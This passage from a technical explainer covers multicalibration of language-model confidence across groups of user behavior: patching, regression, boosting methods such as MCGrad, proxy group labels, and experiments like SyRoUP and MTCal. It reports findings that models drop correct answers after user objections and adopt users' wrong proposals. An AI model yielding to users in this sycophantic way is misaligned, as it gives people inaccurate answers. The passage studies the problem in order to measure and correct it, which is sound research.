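| 3 | Later turn | 0.767 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | Later turn | 0.60 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | Everyone | 0.60 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | Everyone | 0.767 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.0004 |

At the start, the group containing everyone has a bias of zero, so patching it would change nothing. The later turns have a bias of −0.075 and 40% of the data, so patching them would lower the Brier score by 0.4 × 0.075² = 0.00225. The proposal group also has 40% of the data, but its bias is −0.10, so patching it would lower the score by 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.004. That is the largest reduction, so this patch comes first.

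The 600 exchanges without a proposal are now the only ones left at 0.70. Of their answers, 460 are correct, or 76.7%, so the second patch raises the confidence of all 600 to 0.767. This makes confidence too high for the 200 exchanges in later turns, where 0.70 was exactly right. The Brier score still falls because the improvement on the other 400 outweighs the added error on these 200. The third patch then returns the 200 to 0.70. If the algorithm had stopped after two patches, they would have been less well calibrated than before it began.

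The later patches correct kinds of exchange that are not groups on the list. For example, no test on the list selects only first-turn proposals. But after the fourth patch moves the later-turn proposals to 0.55, only the first-turn proposals remain at 0.60, so the fifth patch can raise them to their true rate of 65%.

After six patches, confidence matches accuracy in all four kinds of exchange, and the Brier score has fallen by 0.009. This result depends partly on the numbers used here. In the earlier example with accuracies of 80% and 60%, all three groups start with a bias of zero, so the algorithm would make no patches and the overlap would stay miscalibrated.

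When the user proposes an answer in a new exchange from a later turn, the system starts with a confidence of 0.70, and the first patch lowers it to 0.60. The second and third patches don't apply because the confidence is no longer at the levels they adjust. The fourth lowers it to 0.55 and the last two don't apply, so the user sees 55%.

### Regression on the groups

A much simpler method solves for all the group corrections together. It gives each group g a constant λ(g) and adds up the constants of all the groups that an answer belongs to:

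new confidence = f(x) + Σ λ(g) × g(x).

Ordinary least-squares regression picks the constants that minimize the Brier score. At the minimum, a small change in any λ(g) makes no difference to the score, which means that

E[g(X) × (Y − new confidence)] = 0, for every group g.

The average error within each group is therefore zero, a property called multiaccuracy. Because the regression fits all the constants jointly, it does not count overlaps between groups twice. Detommaso and colleagues use a logistic version, *group-conditional unbiased logistic regression* (GCULR), which keeps confidence between 0 and 1 by making the corrections on the log-odds scale. GCULR resembles Platt scaling with an extra constant for each group.

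In the running example, plain regression gives adjustments of +0.10 for everyone, −0.15 for a proposed answer and −0.10 for a later turn. The resulting confidences are 0.80, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.55, the same as after the six patches. Regression succeeds here because the invented accuracies happen to be additive, meaning that a proposed answer lowers accuracy by 15 points on both first and later turns.

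Suppose instead that only 40% of answers were correct in later turns with a proposal. The regression would then give a confidence of 0.61 for first-turn proposals, where accuracy is 65%, and 0.44 for later-turn proposals, where it is 40%. The average confidence, 0.525, matches the group's accuracy, but the confidence is wrong at both levels. Patching would detect these errors because it checks each confidence level separately. However, the remaining errors of about 4 points are much smaller than the original ones, and the regression estimates only one constant per group, so multiaccuracy can be a sensible choice when labels are scarce.

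### Larger bins and early stopping

Patching can *overfit*, or learn chance patterns in a particular sample, because a group may have only a few labeled answers at a given confidence level. If 4 out of 5 happen to be correct, a patch sets the confidence to 0.80, though the true rate could easily be 0.50. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes to reduce overfitting and called the result *iterative grouped linear binning* (IGLB).

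The algorithm patches all the answers in a group with a confidence of at most p, or all those with at least p, rather than only those with exactly p. Detommaso and colleagues prove that zero bias on all such one-sided sets is equivalent to exact multicalibration, as long as accuracy varies continuously with confidence. For example, if the average bias is zero for answers with confidence up to 0.70 and also for those up to 0.71, it must be zero on average for those in between. Averages over larger sets are less noisy, and the algorithm tends to patch large sets first because the value of a patch is proportional to the share of data it affects.

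IGLB also changes the form of the patch. A one-sided set contains many different confidence values, so moving them all to a single number would throw away information. IGLB instead rescales them as Platt scaling does, with the log-odds of the old confidence as the raw score. It picks the two constants that minimize the Brier score and applies the rescaling only to the chosen set.

Finally, IGLB sets aside some labeled answers and stops as soon as a patch no longer lowers the Brier score on them. It also stops if the next patch would affect too small a share of the data. On the data used for patching, nearly every patch lowers the score, even if it only fits noise, so detecting overfitting requires separate data. These stopping rules may end the algorithm before it reaches the tolerance α. If they do, the formal guarantee of multicalibration no longer applies, and an operator has to measure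 the remaining error in each group.

### Gradient boosting

All the methods so far need a list of groups. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a list of features, such as the turn number, the length of the message and whether the user proposed an answer. Meta uses it on hundreds of its prediction models.

MCGrad builds on *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a widely used learning method. A decision tree splits the data with a series of simple questions and assigns a correction to each final subset, called a leaf. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.

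The important step is to give the trees the current confidence as an additional feature. A leaf can then be something like "later turn, user proposed an answer, confidence between 0.65 and 0.75", which combines a group with a range of confidence levels. The trees search for leaves where confidence and accuracy differ, so nobody has to write the groups down beforehand. The procedure is:

1. Split the labeled answers into a training set and a validation set, and convert each raw confidence to log-odds.
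2. Fit boosted trees on the training set, using the features and the current confidence, and add their output to the log-odds.
3. Multiply the result by a single constant chosen to fit the training set best. Boosting deliberately takes small steps, so the total correction tends to be slightly too small, and this constant makes up for it.
4. Compute the log loss on the validation set, which is the average of −log(probability given to the verdict that occurred). If it has fallen, return to step 2 with the new confidence as the feature.
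5. When the log loss stops falling, discard the last round and refit the remaining rounds on all the labeled answers.

If even the first round fails to lower the log loss on the validation set, MCGrad keeps the original confidence.

The trees in each round remove bias at the levels of the old confidence. As in patching, their corrections change the levels, and there may be bias at the new ones, so several rounds are necessary. If another round barely changes the confidence, the old and new levels are nearly the same, and the result is approximately multicalibrated for all the groups that the trees can express.

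MCGrad also guards against overfitting at extreme confidence levels. Suppose a leaf contains 100 answers with a confidence of 0.02, and all 100 happen to be wrong. The trees could improve their fit by pushing the confidence toward zero, although a few such answers will be correct in future. A minimum number of answers per leaf doesn't prevent this, so MCGrad sets a minimum for the sum of f(x) × (1 − f(x)) over the leaf, where f(x) is the confidence. For 100 answers, this sum is 25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only about 2 at 0.02, so leaves with confidence near 0 or 1 need many more answers.

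Tax and colleagues showed that the multicalibration error is small when the model changes little from one round to the next, but not that these changes shrink. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that they do. If the steps are small enough and the trees fit well in each round, the smallest change in any of the first T rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T. The same rate applies to the multicalibration error on the training data, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. If the trees fit only approximately, the error may level off above zero. The proof for log loss also requires the log-odds to stay bounded, and they may not if the trees perfectly separate correct from incorrect answers.

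The error can shrink much faster, by a constant factor per round, if the corrections vary smoothly with the current confidence and the method minimizes squared error. Ordinary trees don't meet the smoothness condition, because their corrections jump at each split. In tests on five datasets, the changes between rounds still shrank at roughly this faster rate.

Haimovich and colleagues found that the error on held-out data could rise again after the first few rounds, and they recommend choosing the number of rounds by validation, as MCGrad does. For smooth corrections, they derive a rule that the number of rounds should grow with the cube root of the number of labeled examples, so eight times as much data would justify about twice as many rounds.

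### Rounding only once

Standard patching rounds the confidence to a grid of levels after every patch, and the grid is hard to choose. A coarse grid hides errors within each level, while a fine one leaves too few answers at each level to measure accuracy. Because the rounding is repeated, the damage from a poor choice may grow with each patch. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyzes a method that rounds only once, at the end.

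Like MCGrad, it feeds the previous confidence back in as a feature. In each round, a learning algorithm fits a function from the features to a new confidence, with the lowest squared error it can find. The process continues as long as each round lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount, α. Squared error lies between 0 and 1, so at most 1/α rounds can do this. The same argument limits the number of patches.

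What the method guarantees when it stops depends on the updates that the learning algorithm can make:

- If it can add a constant to the confidence of any group, the result is multiaccurate.
- If it can also restrict the change to a chosen interval of confidence, the result is multicalibrated after the final rounding.
- If it can raise confidence in some intervals and lower it in others in a single update, the result is again multicalibrated, and α can be much larger.

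This is because the process stops only when none of these updates would lower the squared error by α or more, so the bias that each update would correct must then be small.

Letting each update change many intervals instead of one can greatly reduce the maximum number of rounds. Let a group's multicalibration error be the sum, over the final bins, of the share of answers in that group and bin times the absolute value of their bias. Suppose the goal is an error of at most 0.1 for every group, with 20 equal bins. The bounds that Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove then require α = 0.00000625 if each update changes a single interval, which allows up to 160,000 rounds. If one update can change all the intervals, α = 0.0025 is enough, and there can be at most 400 rounds. But the learning algorithm must then choose among far more possible updates and may need more data to choose well. The method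 therefore shifts the difficulty caused by rounding to the learning algorithm, and it does not necessarily need fewer labeled examples than patching.

The final rounding is needed to guarantee a small calibration error at each exact confidence value. Suppose a system assigns confidence 0.7001 to every correct answer and 0.6999 to every wrong one, and 70% of its answers are correct. Accuracy is 100% at 0.7001 and 0% at 0.6999, so the ECE over exact values is about 0.42. Rounding both values to 0.70 reduces the ECE to zero, though no user would notice the change. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that without such rounding, the boosted confidence can have a large calibration error at exact values. Since the rounding comes after the learning, an operator can try several bin widths without rerunning the boosting.

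## Which groups should stand for user behavior?

Patching corrects errors only in the groups on its list, and boosting corrects them only in the groups it can build from its features, so someone has to choose which kinds of user behavior to tell apart. A group is useful if the system can recognize it at the time of use, it is common enough to learn from, and the current confidence is wrong on it.

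A group must be recognizable when the model is used, so it cannot be defined by later events. This rules out groups such as "the user will object to this answer", even though records of past conversations contain that information.

Rare groups are hard to learn from because they supply few labeled answers. A group with 1% of the traffic supplies 50 of every 5,000, or about five at each of ten confidence levels. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measured calibration only on topics that made up at least 1% of their labeled sample.

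Detommaso and colleagues look for groups where confidence is wrong by finding groups that correlate with correctness. But the model's confidence may already reflect a group's higher or lower accuracy. If 30% of answers are right after a user objects, and each of those answers has 30% confidence, adding a group for objections changes nothing.

A measured gap may also be due to chance. Tax and colleagues distinguish the size of a gap from the strength of the evidence for it. They sort a group's n answers by confidence and look for the unbroken stretch where verdicts and confidence differ most in total:

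gap = (1/n) × max |Σ (Y − f(x))|, where the sum runs over a stretch.

They then divide the gap by σ = (1/n) × √(Σ f(x)(1 − f(x))), the random variation expected if the confidence were right. For a calibrated score, this ratio averages about 1.6 in large samples. In the running example, the 400 answers after a proposal have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. Taken as one stretch, they have a gap of 0.10 and a σ of 0.023, so the ratio is 4.4 and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The same gap among 20 answers would give a ratio of only about 1. On a long list, some groups will have high ratios by luck, so it is sensible to confirm a new group on fresh labels.

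### From one group to one per input

A single group for everyone gives only marginal calibration. If every input has its own group, Fedorova and colleagues note that the only multicalibrated confidence is the true probability for each input, which nobody can learn. Most inputs appear at most once. Patching would set the confidence for an input that appears once to 0 or 1, depending on its single verdict, and would have no correction for unseen inputs.

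*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that covers the range between these extremes. A small language model converts each question and answer into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A tree then repeatedly splits the space of embeddings in two, and each final cell is a group. There is one group if the tree makes no splits, and up to 2^d groups after d rounds of splitting.

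Each cell gets its own calibrator, which sorts answers into confidence bins and needs perhaps 50 labeled answers per bin. If 10,000 labeled answers are spread evenly, six rounds of splitting give 64 cells with about 156 answers each, enough for three bins. Eight rounds give 256 cells with about 39 answers each, too few for even one bin. Manggala and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the confidence before binning it.

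Their cells do not overlap, so correcting one cell never affects another. But because behaviors overlap, separating every combination of twelve yes-or-no tests could require 4,096 cells. A multicalibration algorithm can instead work with twelve overlapping groups, though it may then miss errors in particular combinations.

### Rules, clusters and questions

There are three main ways to assign exchanges to groups.

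| Method | Cost per answer | Readability | Main labeling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the text | Almost none | High | Misses unexpected wording |
| Clusters of embeddings | One run of a small model | Low, since someone must name the clusters afterwards | Clusters may follow the topic instead of the behavior |
| Yes-or-no questions to a language model | At least one more model call, and a delay | High | Varies with the model and the wording of the question |

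Rules work best for facts the system already records. A turn counter makes no mistakes, and a language detector makes few on long messages. Searching for phrases is less reliable. A search for "I think it's" would miss "Lyon, surely?" and wrongly flag "I think it's a fascinating subject."

Clustering finds groups without anyone defining them. Fedorova and colleagues computed embeddings of questions, compressed each one to 20 numbers and fitted a statistical model that gives each question a probability of belonging to each cluster. They assigned each question to every cluster for which its probability was at least average, so clusters could overlap. On MMLU, this produced 39 clusters, and 37.7% of questions belonged to more than one. The clusters matched school subjects fairly well. The chemistry cluster contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions and 28 of the 31 college ones.

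Clustering questions by their embeddings tends to group them by subject, which could be a weakness when the groups should reflect user behavior. "What is the capital of France?" and "The capital of France is Lyon, isn't it?" may have similar embeddings because they share a subject, although only the second proposes an answer. Clusters can also use more than the question. Detommaso and colleagues included the raw confidence score, and Manggala and colleagues included the answer.

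One way to form groups is to ask a language model about the behavior directly, with a question such as "Does the user's latest message put forward a specific answer?" Detommaso and colleagues note that such groups are easy to understand and extend, but cost more and slow the system down. For most of their question sets, they also asked a language model to come up with the categories. The questions need careful wording. For example, when Fedorova and colleagues ask whether a model corrected itself, they tell the labeler not to count a word like "wait" unless a real revision follows.

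Tax and colleagues argue that practitioners struggle to list the groups. They may not have decided which groups matter, the groups' definitions may change over time, or they may only want better predictions overall. MCGrad doesn't need such a list, but someone still has to turn a user's message into features by one of these three methods.

### When the group label is a guess

A phrase search or a language model's yes-or-no answer can be wrong about what the user did. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues derive a limit on the harm such errors can do in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025). They study predictions about people when the data lack attributes such as race or sex, so a classifier has to guess them from other features. The guessed group is called a *proxy*.

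Let err be the share of all cases that the proxy misclassifies, and let a group's error be its share of the data times its ECE. Then

error on the true group ≤ error on the proxy + min(err, √(Brier score × err)).

The true group and the proxy differ only in the misclassified cases. Confidence and verdict both lie between 0 and 1, so each of these cases can add at most 1 to the difference, and together they add at most err. The square root gives a tighter limit if the Brier score is below err. Language models' Brier scores are often above 0.1, so the limit for a reasonably accurate recognizer is usually err.

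Suppose a recognizer for proposed answers misclassifies 2% of all exchanges, and the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on the exchanges it flags. If 40% of exchanges actually contain a proposal, the ECE among them is at most 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. If only 5% do, the limit rises to 0.02/0.05 = 0.40, which is too loose to be reassuring.

The actual error can be much smaller. In the running example, suppose the recognizer misses a random quarter of the 400 proposals and makes no other mistakes. Patching moves confidence to 0.60 for the 300 proposals the recognizer catches. The 100 it misses stay with the 600 exchanges that contain no proposal. These 700 answers are 74.3% correct, so patching moves their confidence to 0.743. Average confidence across all 400 proposals is now 3.6 points too high instead of 10. The true group's error is 0.014, while the formula guarantees only that it is at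 most 0.10.

But for the 100 missed proposals, confidence is now 14.3 points too high, which is worse than before the correction. If a recognizer mostly misses people who write in dialect or another language, the correction makes confidence scores for those people less reliable, even though it improves the average.

Bharti and colleagues tested their limit on chest X-rays, using proxies for the patient's sex and race. For one model, patching over the proxies lowered the guaranteed maximum error from 0.42 to 0.13. For two others, the error on the proxies was already about 0.03, yet the guaranteed maximum was 0.11 and 0.12. More patching barely lowered it, because most of it came from errors in the group labels. An operator needs a better recognizer to reduce those errors. The operator can measure the recognizer's error rate on separate messages that people have sorted by behavior, without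 anyone having to judge the answers.

### Groups that depend on the answer

Once the model has replied, a system can test whether the reply agrees with the user's proposal and whether it abandons the model's previous answer, but it cannot test whether the proposal is wrong.

Tran's counts for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that such tests can separate right answers from wrong ones. After a user objected without naming an alternative, 60 of 200 answers (30%) were correct. The model had replaced 71 right answers with wrong ones and 12 wrong answers with right ones. At most 14% of the changed answers were therefore correct (12 of 83), and fewer if the model also replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones. At least 41% of the answers it kept were correct (48 of 117). A single group for objections would give changed and kept answers the same 30% estimate.

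Raw confidence may not provide this warning. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from three datasets and then received a persuasive message challenging its answer. Among the conversations where token probability rose, an average of 23.7% went from a correct answer to an incorrect one. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.064 at the first turn to 0.264 at the second, which also supports grouping by turn number.

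In Tran's experiments, objecting and naming an answer had different effects, so "objects" and "proposes an answer" should be separate tests. Sicilia and colleagues sort exchanges only by the user's message, but they too suggest that a model may be more confident when its answer agrees with a confident user.

Who supplied the answer also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a cluster of wrong answers that received confidence near zero when the user supplied them but up to 60% when they appeared as the assistant's own. In Kim and Kang's experiments, a model's own wrong answer received 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. A system could test where an answer came from by running the question again without the user's proposal. If the model's answer changes, it may have adopted the first one from the user. This test roughly doubles the computation,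 and random variation between runs would cause some false alarms.

### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues base groups on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. They call a group *externally important* if calibration on it is a goal in itself. Medical questions are an example, because misplaced confidence could harm someone. They call other groups *internally important* if they are worth adding only because they expose errors that the externally important groups miss.

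The formal definition compares the two lists during greedy patching. Extra groups are internally important if at least one of these conditions holds:

- At some step of patching with the required groups, a patch on an extra group would have been more valuable than the one chosen.
- When patching with the required groups is finished, an extra group is still miscalibrated by more than the tolerance.

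Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the Brier score only if they are internally important. If they are not, patching with the extra groups included makes the same patches and stops at the same point, so the result is identical. The proof assumes that ties go to the required groups.

However, an internally important group can make the result worse. In one of their examples, three equally common inputs, A, B and C, have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 and starting confidences of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains A and B, patching corrects both and leaves C at 0.2, and the Brier score falls from 0.56 to 0.13.

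If "everyone" is added as a second group, the most valuable patch covers A and C, which share the level 0.2, and moves both to their average of 0.8. All three inputs are then at 0.8. The remaining errors are within the example's loose tolerance, so patching stops with a Brier score of 0.32. A stricter tolerance would not separate A from B, because every group contains either both or neither. It is therefore worth checking on held-out answers that a new group helps.

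In the experiments, Qwen3-8B answered questions from four benchmarks with step-by-step reasoning, and its raw confidence came from P(True). Another model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated at least two answers as plausible or checked a step independently. The table shows Brier scores on held-out questions after patching with different groups.

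| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Everyone | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Topics and reasoning, labeled by Qwen3-4B | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| Topics and simple text rules for reasoning | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.113 |

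Adding the reasoning groups to topics lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. The smallest reduction, on PopQA, is about the size of the standard error of each score. Calibration within topics was about as good as before.

Calibrating by topic missed some errors. For example, after this calibration, MMLU answers about computer security with confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% for the other 53 answers, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, and judging by the figures, the less accurate group had only 34 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a difference of 40 points is too large to be rounding or noise.

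Calibrating by reasoning group also gave better calibration within topics than marginal calibration did, even when the algorithm had no information about topics. In all six topics the researchers displayed, marginally calibrated scores were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not, so the same correction could help across topics. On PopQA, though, grouping by topic alone gave a better Brier score than grouping by reasoning alone.

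The choice of labeler made a considerable difference. On three of the four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's labels helped less than both Gemma4-31B's labels and simple text rules. The rules measured the length of the reasoning and how often it used expressions such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think", with cutoffs chosen from labeled answers. On those three benchmarks, they achieved about 60% of the gain from Gemma4-31B's labels and took almost no compute.

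Questions written for one task may help little in another. In a test on detecting unsafe responses, adding the same ten questions to topics lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Five more questions about safety reasoning lowered it to 0.102, but the error in the worst topic rose.

Corrections based on reasoning also transferred better to new question sets. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one benchmark and tested them on another, using topics and reasoning together beat using topics alone in all twelve combinations, and using reasoning alone did best in eleven. But corrections fitted on PopQA, where only 21% of answers were correct, made the Brier score on MMLU worse than no correction.

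The method requires only that the system can read the written reasoning and that the text correlates with errors. The reasoning need not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. These experiments did not include users who object or propose answers, so they support behavior groups only by analogy, in that both kinds of group describe how an exchange went rather than what it was about.

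### An illustrative list

The list below is an untested illustration. The expected errors are based mainly on experiments with small open models, and they vary with the model and the source of the confidence.

The size of an effect can vary too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study by Fanous and colleagues in which models switched from correct to incorrect answers in 14.7% of cases after disagreement. In Tran's work, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 60% of its correct answers after a plain objection. Some effects are only hypotheses. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model's own earlier answers can shift its confidence when a user asks for more detail without agreeing or disagreeing.

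| Behavior group | Recognition test | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Later turn | Turn counter is above 1 | Corrections fitted to first answers no longer fit |
| User proposes an answer | Ask a language model whether the message names a specific answer | Confidence too high when the model adopts wrong guesses |
| User objects without naming an answer | Ask a language model, or search for phrases like "that's wrong" | Confidence too high after right answers are abandoned |
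| User repeats a question | Embedding is close to an earlier message from the same user | Verbalized confidence falls more than accuracy |
| User asks for more detail | Ask a language model whether the message is a neutral follow-up | Possible drift caused by the model's own earlier text |
| User asks the model to check an answer | Ask a language model whether the user wants an answer rated | Confidence differs from that for the model's own answers |
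| User wants only a short answer | Search for "one word", "just the answer" and similar phrases | Token probability shifts with the instruction |
| User adds praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks | Ask a language model whether part of the message has no bearing on the question | Stated confidence rises without a matching rise in accuracy |
| User writes in a language other than English | Language detector | Confidence too high where the model knows less |
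| Answer agrees with the user's proposal | Compare the two answers, allowing for different names and spellings | Token probability too high for a copied answer |
| Answer changed since the last turn | Compare the model's last two answers to the same question | Confidence too high after a right answer is replaced |
| Answer unchanged after an objection | Combine the test for objections with a comparison of answers | Confidence too low for an answer the model kept |

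Suppose the model answers "Paris", the user writes "No, it's Lyon", and the model switches to "Lyon". This exchange belongs to four groups: later turns, exchanges where the user has proposed an answer, answers that agree with the user's proposal, and changed answers. If nearly every changed answer in the labeled data also agrees with the user's proposal, the last two groups are almost the same, and keeping both would add little.

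## What have experiments with group-wise recalibration found?

The experiments closest to multicalibration by user behavior put each exchange into exactly one group, based on either what the user suggested or the turn of the conversation. Other experiments allow overlapping groups but define them by topic or demographic traits. None of these studies multicalibrates a language model's confidence over overlapping behavior groups, so any judgment of that idea has to rely on results from related settings.

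### Users who suggest answers

Sicilia and colleagues extended Platt scaling to take account of the user's message. They call the method SyRoUP, short for "Sycophancy-Robust Uncertainty Estimation through Platt Scaling". If z is the raw score, q is the corrected confidence and k is the kind of message, then

log(q / (1 − q)) = α·z + β + γ(k) + δ(k)·z.

There are four kinds of message: the user suggests no answer, suggests one without saying how sure they are, suggests one with low confidence, or suggests one with high confidence. Collecting terms gives a slope of α + δ(k) and a constant of β + γ(k), so each kind of message gets its own Platt scaling. On the fitting data, this gives multiaccuracy for the four groups, which don't overlap.

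The researchers simulated users by prompting the model twice for each question, once with a correct suggestion and once with a random wrong one. They added a sentence in which the user claimed to be about 20% or about 80% sure. They then discarded some exchanges to get the share of correct suggestions they wanted. "Calibrated" users were right 20% of the time when they claimed to be 20% sure and 80% when they claimed to be 80% sure. Uncalibrated users were right half the time, whatever they claimed.

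In the main test, the model predicted the outcomes of 800 unfinished conversations, such as negotiations. The table shows the percentage of the variance in correctness that each method explained. A score of zero means the confidence was no better than always stating the overall accuracy, and a negative score means it was worse.

| Source of the confidence | Calibrated users: Platt scaling | Calibrated users: SyRoUP | Uncalibrated users: Platt scaling | Uncalibrated users: SyRoUP |
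|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.99 | 2.23 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Token probability | −0.55 | 5.01 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Token probability, when the prompt also asks for a confidence | −0.18 | 1.35 | −0.35 | −0.70 |

With calibrated users, SyRoUP helped for all three sources. With uncalibrated users, it helped slightly for one and hurt for two, probably because the extra constants fitted noise. The best result, a rise from −0.55% to 5.01%, is still modest. If half the answers were correct, it would lower the Brier score from 0.251 to 0.237. The standard deviation of the 5.01% figure was large, at 2.26 points.

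Most of the gain seems to come from knowing how reliable the users are. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount whether the user claimed to be 80% or 20% sure. The difference was less than 3 points for every model, both on the conversations and on ordinary questions, so the models gave hesitant users' suggestions almost as much weight as confident users'. But when users were calibrated, hesitant ones were wrong more often, and so was a model that followed them. SyRoUP could learn this pattern from the labels, but it had much less to learn when users' stated confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

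A second test used 3,900 difficult questions, many of them about logic or science, with users who either suggested nothing or gave a suggestion without a confidence. When every suggestion was correct, Platt scaling explained 2.0% of the variance and SyRoUP explained 13.1%. When a quarter were correct, they explained 4.7% and 4.9%. This fits the suggestions' effect on accuracy, since a category that hardly affects accuracy provides little useful information for calibration. Suggestions that were always correct raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points, while suggestions that were correct a quarter of the time changed it by less than 7.

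Sicilia and colleagues also report that suggestions usually lowered the Brier score, but this does not necessarily mean that confidence becomes more trustworthy when users propose answers. On the conversations, the score fell by 0.07 to 0.13 when the suggestions were all right or all wrong, and by less than 0.04 when they were mixed. A likely reason is that uniformly right or wrong suggestions push accuracy toward 100% or 0%, which makes the verdicts easier to predict. A model that always adopted wrong answers would be very easy to calibrate, even though it would be useless.

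The experiment does give one good reason to define groups by the user's message. Only 1.5% of the explanations that Qwen2 72B wrote for its predictions mentioned relying on the user's suggestion, so a group based on the model's written reasoning would miss most cases of this influence. However, the task was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which kind of message they had written, while a deployed system would have to recognize it.

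### Persuasion over several turns

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* describes MTCal, a calibrator that corrects confidence separately at each turn. The researchers asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions) and Natural Questions (based on web searches). After each answer, they replied with one of eight challenges, such as "Are you certain about that?" or a claim that most people would disagree. Each conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns.

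For Llama-3.1-8B, one challenge raised the ECE of token probability by about 10 to 20 points, depending on the dataset. The model became more overconfident each time.

MTCal is a small neural network that reads the language model's internal state. It learns from group accuracies instead of individual verdicts:

1. Sort the labeled answers from each turn into bins by token probability.
2. Compute the accuracy in each bin.
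3. Train the network to output that accuracy for every answer in the bin, by minimizing the squared difference.

A second-turn answer with a token probability of 0.8 therefore gets a different target from a first-turn answer with the same probability. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network with targets that pooled all the turns. They trained each calibrator on 800 questions. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

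| Method | ECE, first turn | ECE, second turn | Brier score, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.173 | 0.281 | 0.253 |
| Platt scaling | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.233 |
| Network with pooled targets | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.207 |
| MTCal | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.194 |

The contrast was largest for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, where second-turn ECE was 0.264 for raw token probability, 0.213 for the network with pooled targets and 0.023 for MTCal. Over all turns, the network with pooled targets had an ECE of only 0.084, so the usual measurement, which pools the turns, would not have shown most of its second-turn error.

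The pooled network is a fairer comparison than raw token probability because it has the same inputs and labels as MTCal. But its targets almost guarantee that it will be miscalibrated at individual turns. Suppose answers with a token probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time at the first turn and 50% at the second, and both turns are equally common. The pooled target is 65% for both turns, which is 15 points too low at the first and 15 too high at the second. A network trained directly on right-or-wrong verdicts from all turns might learn the difference without turn-specific targets. The comparison did not include such a network, so the results show that pooled targets harm calibration, but not that turn-specific targets are necessary.

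MTCal can also respond to more than the turn number because it sees the whole conversation. In one example, a model correctly named Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as the model kept this answer through two challenges, then fell to 0.44 when it switched to Henry of Grosmont. This is only one conversation, but it shows the kind of difference between kept and changed answers that a group for changed answers is meant to capture.

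When the researchers trained MTCal on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ and NQ, calibration was only slightly worse than when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. All the challenges came from the same eight messages, so the results don't show how MTCal would handle other kinds of pushback. MTCal also needs access to the model's internal state, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

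### Separate categories and overlapping groups

SyRoUP's four kinds of message are mutually exclusive, and so are MTCal's turns. This makes the corrections easy to fit, but a model calibrated on one set of categories may still be miscalibrated on another.

The running example shows the problem. The table compares two corrections that each use a single way of sorting the exchanges.

| Kind of exchange | Accuracy | Confidence if sorted by proposal | Confidence if sorted by turn |
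|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, no answer proposed | 80% | 76.7% | 75% |
| First turn, user proposes an answer | 65% | 60% | 75% |
| Later turn, no answer proposed | 70% | 76.7% | 62.5% |
| Later turn, user proposes an answer | 55% | 60% | 62.5% |

Recalibrating separately for exchanges with and without a proposal makes average confidence correct for each, but leaves it 5.8 points too high on later turns. Recalibrating by turn instead corrects average confidence across turns and leaves it 8.75 points too high after proposals. Multicalibration would require confidence to be right on later turns and after proposals at once.

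An operator could instead cross SyRoUP's four kinds of message with MTCal's five turns. This would make 20 cells, which is feasible, but the number soon becomes unmanageable as the operator adds more tests. Multicalibration avoids this, but researchers have so far tested it mainly on other kinds of groups.

### Groups based on topic and meaning

Detommaso and colleagues tested multicalibration with four open language models and six sets of questions. They fit the corrections on 80% of each set and tested them on the other 20%. The raw score was P(True), and the groups were overlapping clusters of embeddings. The table shows Brier scores averaged over the four models. "Scaling" applies the same correction in every group, similar to Platt scaling.

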